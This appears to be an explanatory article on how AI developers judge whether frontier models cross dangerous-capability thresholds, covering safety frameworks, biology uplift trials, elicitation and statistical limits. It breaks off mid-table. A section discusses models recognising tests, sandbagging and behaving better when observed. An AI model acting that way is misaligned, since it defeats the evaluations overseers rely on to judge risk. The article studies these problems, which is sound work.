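# How AI developers determine that a frontier model has crossed a capability threshold

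## What a capability threshold determination is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are three of them, and each publishes a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability the framework describes. A safeguard is any measure that keeps the ability from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks answers about pathogens, or security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A capability threshold determination is the company's formal decision, based on the evidence about a given model, on whether that model has the ability.

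Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In its post introducing the third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would adopt stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar frameworks. In all three, the developer defines the threshold, chooses the tests and judges the result.

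### The three frameworks and their levels

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies High to capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical to those that open a new route with no ready precedent. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

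Anthropic used to number its levels. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a package of safeguards, and ASL-3 is the package for models that might help people with modest resources build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's current policy instead lists four thresholds by description: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Anthropic still uses the ASL-3 label for protections already in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which do not correspond to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

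Biology gives the clearest comparison, because all three companies describe much the same danger there.

- OpenAI's High threshold describes a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making biological or chemical threats that are already known. A novice here is anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field, and the comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
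- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", for example an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".
- Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in the September 2025 edition of its framework, describes a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in set reference scenarios to add expected harm at severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

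None of these definitions includes a test score that marks the threshold. Someone has to judge whether the results meet terms like "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", and most of the difficulty in making determinations comes from this judgment.

### From test results to a finding

When OpenAI plans to release a model, staff first run automated tests, which the company's framework calls scalable evaluations. They test a variant of the model that almost never refuses a request, using its most capable settings and the best supporting software available, so that the scores come close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability.

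Staff submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which could involve expert attempts to misuse the model, a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. The finding does not rest on the scores alone, since the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends for or against release, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

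Anthropic handled Claude Opus 4.6 similarly in February 2026. The threshold was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy's update page that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded in the same entry that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and so did much of the work that a crossing would have required.

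A determination can come out in four ways. The plainest is *not reached*, as with Opus 4.6.

*Alert threshold reached*, a Google DeepMind term, means that a test result has passed a warning mark set below the capability threshold. The model may be near the capability threshold or already at it, and should be studied more closely. OpenAI's indicative thresholds serve a similar purpose, although OpenAI defines them as signs that a model may already have crossed the capability threshold.

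*Treated as reached by precaution* means that the developer applies the safeguards without having established that the model needs them. Anthropic did this when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent two months later. Anthropic explained why in its post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company had "substantial uncertainty" about whether they had passed it, and the science of evaluation could not resolve that uncertainty. In biology, models were passing most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by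 the time such studies finished.

The remaining outcome is *reached*. OpenAI first made this finding at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the threshold for cybersecurity.

### What a finding sets in motion

Under OpenAI's framework, a High finding puts conditions on release that vary by area. For biology and chemistry, the company must have security controls at its High standard, plus safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use the model. For cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model acting against instructions before using it widely inside the company, because a model good at breaking into systems might disable the monitoring around it. For AI self-improvement, it needs only the security controls.

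A Critical finding requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans to release it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical model when it wrote this, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

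### How Anthropic changed the consequences

Anthropic's rule was once at least as strict. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it therefore could not proceed with the model until the safeguards were ready.

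Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed most of the gate. Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous evidence made a weak public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the highest levels looked impossible for one company to build alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

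GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the commitments that Anthropic still makes unilaterally. At the chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic commits to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, it commits to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. At the threshold for automated research, it commits to pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that the company can revise. The goals include unconventional security research and keeping central logs of all critical AI development, which other AI systems search for signs of trouble.

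An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model over the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Separately, if every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does. The company admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether either situation holds.

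Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and said the old one had contained promises that people relied on when making important decisions. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fairly answers the charge of bad faith, but a finding on automated research still has less effect than it did. It used to stop a model that lacked safeguards, and now, outside the two competitor scenarios, it mostly starts projects and reports. The chemical and biological protections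 are firmer, since Anthropic still says it will maintain them whatever other developers do.

Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, kept this structure but changed the automated-research threshold to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress steady or slowing. Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions in its Risk Reports, the assessments it publishes every three to six months, and must show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as previously required. The policy also requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. Version 3.4 allows several reviewers to divide that work.

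### The determinations so far

Anthropic was the first to test the new arrangement. On 10 November 2026 it amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) covers the financial side of the filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-signed by a bot, quotes the safety passage, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it met the automated-research threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic says that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling in the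 pace of AI progress as well as an observed one. But they leave unclear which model, if any, now triggers the rule on outside review.

| Date | Developer | Model | Domain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Treated as reached by precaution (ASL-3) |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached; capability level not reached |
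| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical | Treated as reached by precaution (High) |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | Not reached (High) |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as reached by precaution (High) |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Not reached |
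| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not reached |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Models as of 15 July | AI research | Not reached |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Reached (Critical) |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI research | Not reached, with stated uncertainty |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | No single model | AI research | Reached, on expected progress |

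Outsiders sometimes disagree with these determinations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Anthropic's next large safety decision was a training delay rather than a threshold determination. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to strengthen protection of the weights and its standards for alignment. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called the delay precautionary and said that no incident had prompted it. He may extend it if progress by January does not satisfy him, and according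 to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, so such a delay does not require a threshold finding.

Developers made the earliest of these determinations under voluntary policies alone, but legislators have since attached duties to them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In July 2025, the Commission published the accompanying Code of Practice, which developers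 can sign to show that they comply.

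## Testing for the capability that a threshold describes

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a model reaches the company's High threshold for biology if it "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Developers can't test this directly, because they would have to give novices a model and wait to see whether they built a weapon. Instead, they describe how such an attack might unfold, identify the steps at which a novice would probably fail, and test whether a model gets people past those steps. Each stage of this process adds assumptions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways".

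### From a sentence to pass marks

A threat model outlines who the attacker is, what they want to make, and how far they could get without the AI model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it kept the attacker named in its threshold, a person or group with a basic technical background, and focused on the biological attacks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It compared the model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2023. The same model's uplift could be larger when measured against OpenAI's baseline of 2021, before chatbots were widely used.

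Developers next look for the bottlenecks in making a weapon. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic consulted specialists at the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. They said that making a weapon takes knowledge and skill, fails easily, and often includes one or more steps where most attempts would stall. They also expected a model to help mainly through long processes with many exchanges, rather than by supplying single facts. Anthropic therefore studies long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and has questions for each.

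Small differences in a threshold's wording affect which tests matter. Anthropic describes its threshold in one place as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, and in another as help to "create/obtain and deploy" them. Under the first wording, strong help at a single stage could be enough to cross the threshold. Under the second, the model has to help with the whole process, so a single stage that it cannot get a novice through is strong evidence that it has not crossed the threshold.

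A score means little until someone sets a pass mark for it. Anthropic uses two kinds of test. A rule-out test has a mark that any dangerous model should reach, so a model that falls short is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test demands reliable performance on realistic tasks, so a model that passes is probably over the threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder to build and usually need human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests were of the rule-out kind. Its biology tests for Claude Opus 4 included these:

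| Test | Pass mark | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above the mark, like the previous model |
| 33 written questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Two long virology tasks, which the model does alone | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, scored over five attempts |
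| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Expert red-teaming | None; experts write a judgment | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors remain |

The model scored above the rule-in mark on one long task and in the middle zone on the other, but did slightly worse than its predecessors on the weapons questions. No formula combines these results, so staff had to weigh them.

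In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried to specify the whole rule in advance by defining each phrase common to the safety frameworks in measurable terms. For biology, they defined a non-expert as someone with at least one college course in the subject but no completed degree in it. Scenarios had to aim at 100 or more casualties. "Material uplift" meant a statistically significant improvement in an attack plan, equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. The improvement had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an existing plan. A separate criterion was whether specialists rated at least 10% of sampled conversations as expert-level teaching.

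The study had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In biology, specialists rated 19% of conversations as expert-level, so the unreleased model met that criterion, but the plans showed no material uplift. Whether the model could "significantly help" therefore depended on which of two reasonable readings was used. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and Amazon added safeguards in that area and retested before wider release.

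The rule is also strict. Gupta and colleagues required all their capability criteria to hold at once and corrected for the number of comparisons, which raises the evidence needed for each. This strictness guards against mistaking noise for uplift, the usual concern in science, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss. In a safety decision, missing real uplift may be the more harmful error.

### What each kind of evidence can show

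Knowledge benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers. They are inexpensive, anyone can repeat them on each new model, and developers can give the same questions to human experts for comparison. The result of that comparison depends heavily on the expert baseline. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent and earlier models on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a task and rarely write down. All the models beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A model that can browse the web may also find the answers online, in which case its score overstates its ability to work out a problem. Even if the model doesn't look up the answers, a high score shows only that it can answer the questions, and a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask.

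Long agent tasks resemble the threat more closely. The model gets software tools and a goal, and has to carry out many steps without help, so testers can see where it fails. The result depends heavily on how testers count attempts. On a set of creative biology questions, Anthropic measured an average score of 0.45 for Claude Opus 4, but 0.81 when it kept the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average there because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. For one of the long virology tasks in the table, it reported the best of five attempts. Either choice is defensible, but it can determine whether a model reaches the pass mark. These tasks also run entirely on a computer, so they leave out the physical work.

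In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and try to get dangerous help from it. They can find weaknesses that no fixed test was designed to catch. OpenAI had seven experts each spend three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. The experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, particularly for graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. These findings don't show how many novices would succeed. Gupta and colleagues point out that red-teaming can show that a dangerous answer exists, but without a comparison group it cannot show that people in general do better with the model.

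Controlled uplift trials compare a group that works with the model to one that works without it, and the difference between them estimates what the model adds. These trials match the wording of the thresholds better than any other test, but they are slow, expensive and usually small. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run one. "Uplift" also covers very different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the colloquial label for such studies because it leaves the design, the quantity measured and the direction of the effect unstated.

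### Elicitation

These tests measure what testers manage to get a model to do. If testers use poor prompts, leave out a useful tool or allow too little time, the model scores below its actual capability. Such mistakes almost never make a model look more capable than it is, so they bias the result towards finding that the threshold has not been reached. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

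Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is, so developers test variants that rarely refuse, known as "helpful-only" versions. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 search and biology tools, let it reason at length, and rewrote its prompts after studying failures. Helpful-only versions are not always the strongest. On one of the long virology tasks, the finished models scored higher than the helpful-only versions Anthropic tested. Some developers also train the model on the dangerous task, a method called adversarial fine-tuning, which matters most when they plan to release the weights.

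SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent show how elicitation can fail. According to OpenAI, the product's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of thought instead of searching, running code and reasoning over many steps. It then scored below o3, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of questions. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the newer system knew less biology.

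In trials with people, the participants have to draw out the models' capabilities themselves. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices several leading models and up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

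It is debatable whether a developer should correct for this. If real attackers are equally clumsy with models, the novices' results are realistic. But the participants had no strong reason to persist, while an attacker might spend months learning what works. The experts in OpenAI's review thought the real danger came from a resourceful novice who was willing to keep going, and the average result across novices in a trial is weak evidence of what such a person could do.

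### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran its trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, both give or take 13 points. A group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each Claude group's average by the control group's, which gave 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

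The figure for Opus 4 was below the 2.8 mark that Anthropic had considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out and released the model under ASL-3 safeguards. The size of the groups supports that caution. At the outer edges of the stated margins, the ratio could be as low as about 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as about 6.3 (76 divided by 12). That range includes both of Anthropic's marks.

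Anthropic's analysis set the upper mark, for significant additional risk, at an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. With a control score of 25%, even a group that wrote perfect plans would show an uplift of only 4 times. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups' scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75. The trial could therefore help to rule out the capability, but no result could have shown that the model had it.

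The trial also measured only written plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such trials as imperfect proxies, because a real attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence. In 2024 the company ran a small laboratory study of basic procedures, with eight participants, and saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. This left it unclear how useful the model was, but suggested that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed.

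### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and divided them at random into two groups. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

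The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

A confidence interval shows how much that result leaves open. The observed difference is 5.2 minus 6.6, or about −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

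$$\sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{77} + \frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{76}} \approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 7.5 points, and so runs from roughly 9 points below zero to 6 points above. The method is approximate when so few people succeed, but the conclusion does not depend on the decimals. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a gain of 6 points would nearly double that share. The trial is compatible with such a gain, and also with models making novices worse. Hong and colleagues express the same uncertainty as a ratio: people with models succeeded 0.79 times as often, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

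"No significant difference" here means that the trial could not distinguish the effect from zero. The researchers had designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other measures weakly suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing and maintaining cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their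 most helpful resource.

A very large effect on finishing these tasks is unlikely for untrained novices using the models of mid-2025, because the jump of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for lies far outside the interval. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using models, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for advice, and newer models have since appeared.

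Zhang and colleagues found uplift of more than 4 times with models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their tasks were done on a computer and required only a correct answer. In the laboratory trial, participants also had to choose the right materials and carry out the work by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should not directly compare uplift figures from such different settings, and should measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately. A developer that cites only one of these studies can make the same generation of models look alarming or nearly harmless, depending on which study it cites.

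### When every attempt fails

Many tests of dangerous capability end without a single success. A model might attempt a long task ten times and fail each time, which sounds conclusive. Suppose, though, that its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself ten times. The largest p that would still produce ten failures at least 5% of the time is

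$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 26%. A model with a 26% success rate would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in three tries. Lowering the limit to 5% requires 59 straight failures, and lowering it to 1% requires 299.

Some common methods understate this uncertainty. Testers often estimate a margin of error by resampling, which means drawing repeatedly from the attempts they already have and seeing how much the average varies. If all ten attempts failed, every sample contains only failures, and the estimated margin is zero. OpenAI uses resampling for its confidence intervals and cautions that they can be too narrow when there are few attempts and the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The intervals also leave out the variation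 between problems. Repeating one virology problem many times gives little evidence of how the model would do on another.

### Tests that models have already passed

A rule-out test stops working once every new model passes it, because it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Testers then call the test saturated. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions that SecureBio wrote about practical laboratory problems. Experts averaged 22.1% on it. Anthropic considered the test saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4 because the company's previous model had already beaten the experts. Scores kept rising after that. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, gives that model's score as 57.4%.

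The test was built only to show when a model lacks the capability. Failing the questions is good evidence that a model cannot guide a novice through laboratory work, but passing them does not show whether a novice would ask the right things, understand the answers and manage the physical steps. For example, OpenAI found that every model scored above the average human baseline of 40% on its virology test with images, including the much older GPT-4o. OpenAI had treated its models before ChatGPT agent as below High, so beating that baseline did not amount to reaching the threshold.

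A saturated test can still show whether a new model is better than the last one. But a small improvement is weak evidence that the new model is below a threshold, because models can cross it through a series of small gains, none of which looks important. Anthropic calls this a "frog-boiling" effect, and for that reason did not treat its creative biology questions as a strong basis for ruling out its next threshold.

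Developers can write harder questions, but models eventually get nearly all of those right too, and the questions still do not measure physical work. The alternative is to run more trials with people. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a 2026 virology trial recorded an average of 4.3 critical failures among people using Claude Mythos Preview, against 6.6 among people using the earlier Opus 4.6. Counting the errors that would make a plan fail can still show progress after multiple-choice scores stop being informative, but it measures plans rather than physical work.

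### When a model recognises the test

A low score is evidence that a model has not reached the threshold only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also behave better than it would with real users.

Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and ordinary use and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Because the researchers asked the question outright,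 the scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the matter unprompted.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, while answering web-research questions, guessed that it was taking a benchmark and correctly named it. It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

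The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. The same paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so its earlier good conduct had partly depended on recognising the test. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which inserting or deleting such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a further study, which found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

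Most of these experiments concern how models behave rather than what they can do, and none shows a model hiding biological knowledge from its testers. Still, they make a negative result less convincing, because the developer needs some reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could. A positive result is harder to doubt because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, although Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognizes a test may exploit that to cheat.

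Developers can look for signs that a model is holding back by reading its reasoning, or by altering its internal activations so that it treats a test as real use. Altering activations requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

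## Declaring that a threshold has not been reached

Developers usually determine that a model has not crossed a given threshold. They check each new model against several thresholds, and even a model that reaches one usually falls short of the others. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic determined at least four times that a model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

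To support a finding that a model has not reached a threshold, developers usually argue that it fails a test any model at the threshold would have to pass, that it is no more capable than a model they have already cleared, or that experts who worked with it think it falls short.

### The arguments and what defeats them

The argument from failed tests needs a task that almost any dangerous model could do. Suppose that staff initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 30%. A dangerous model would fail the test 10% of the time, and a harmless one 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

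$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 0.05.$$

Now suppose that poor prompting makes a dangerous model fail half the time. The same failed test then leaves a 21% chance that the model is dangerous. These invented numbers illustrate how much weak elicitation, or a model that holds back, weakens the argument. The argument also fails if attackers can get around the task, for instance by using ordinary software for that step. It can't be made at all once a test is saturated, because models no longer fail it.

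A developer can save a lot of work by comparing a new model with one it has already cleared. Anthropic made this comparison in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, which did not advance the frontier set by the company's most capable model, according to the Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026). It reasoned similarly about Claude Sonnet 5 in June. In July it described Claude Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had released the month before.

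If a developer wrongly clears one model, the mistake carries over to every later model cleared by comparison with it. If the developer is 80% sure that the first model is below a threshold, proving that a second model is equally capable makes it only 80% sure about the second. Small gains between models can also add up until one crosses the threshold, a risk known as the "frog-boiling" effect. On a scale where the threshold is 100, a model at 90 is safely below it, but if each new model scores 3% higher than the last, the fourth successor scores 101.

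A comparison of "overall" capability can also hide a gain in the one skill that matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, thought Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, he accepts the comparison with the stronger model, provided someone has confirmed that Opus 5's greater speed and 50% lower price don't change the conclusion. The lower price could matter because it lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money.

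Expert judgment covers what tests miss, such as whether the parts of a long plan fit together. It fails if equally qualified experts disagree, or if the weaknesses they noticed in the model disappear with better software or a more skilled user. Experts also see only what a model does over hours or days, while a weapons programme could work with it for a year.

### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

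On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the same weights with some of those filters lifted, and only vetted partners can use it.

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could take an agent from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

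For each automated test, Anthropic set a mark that it would consider notable:

| Test | Relevant to | Mark | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 2 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting how they perform | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants; a higher mark at the best participant | Above the lower mark |
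| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Above the mark |

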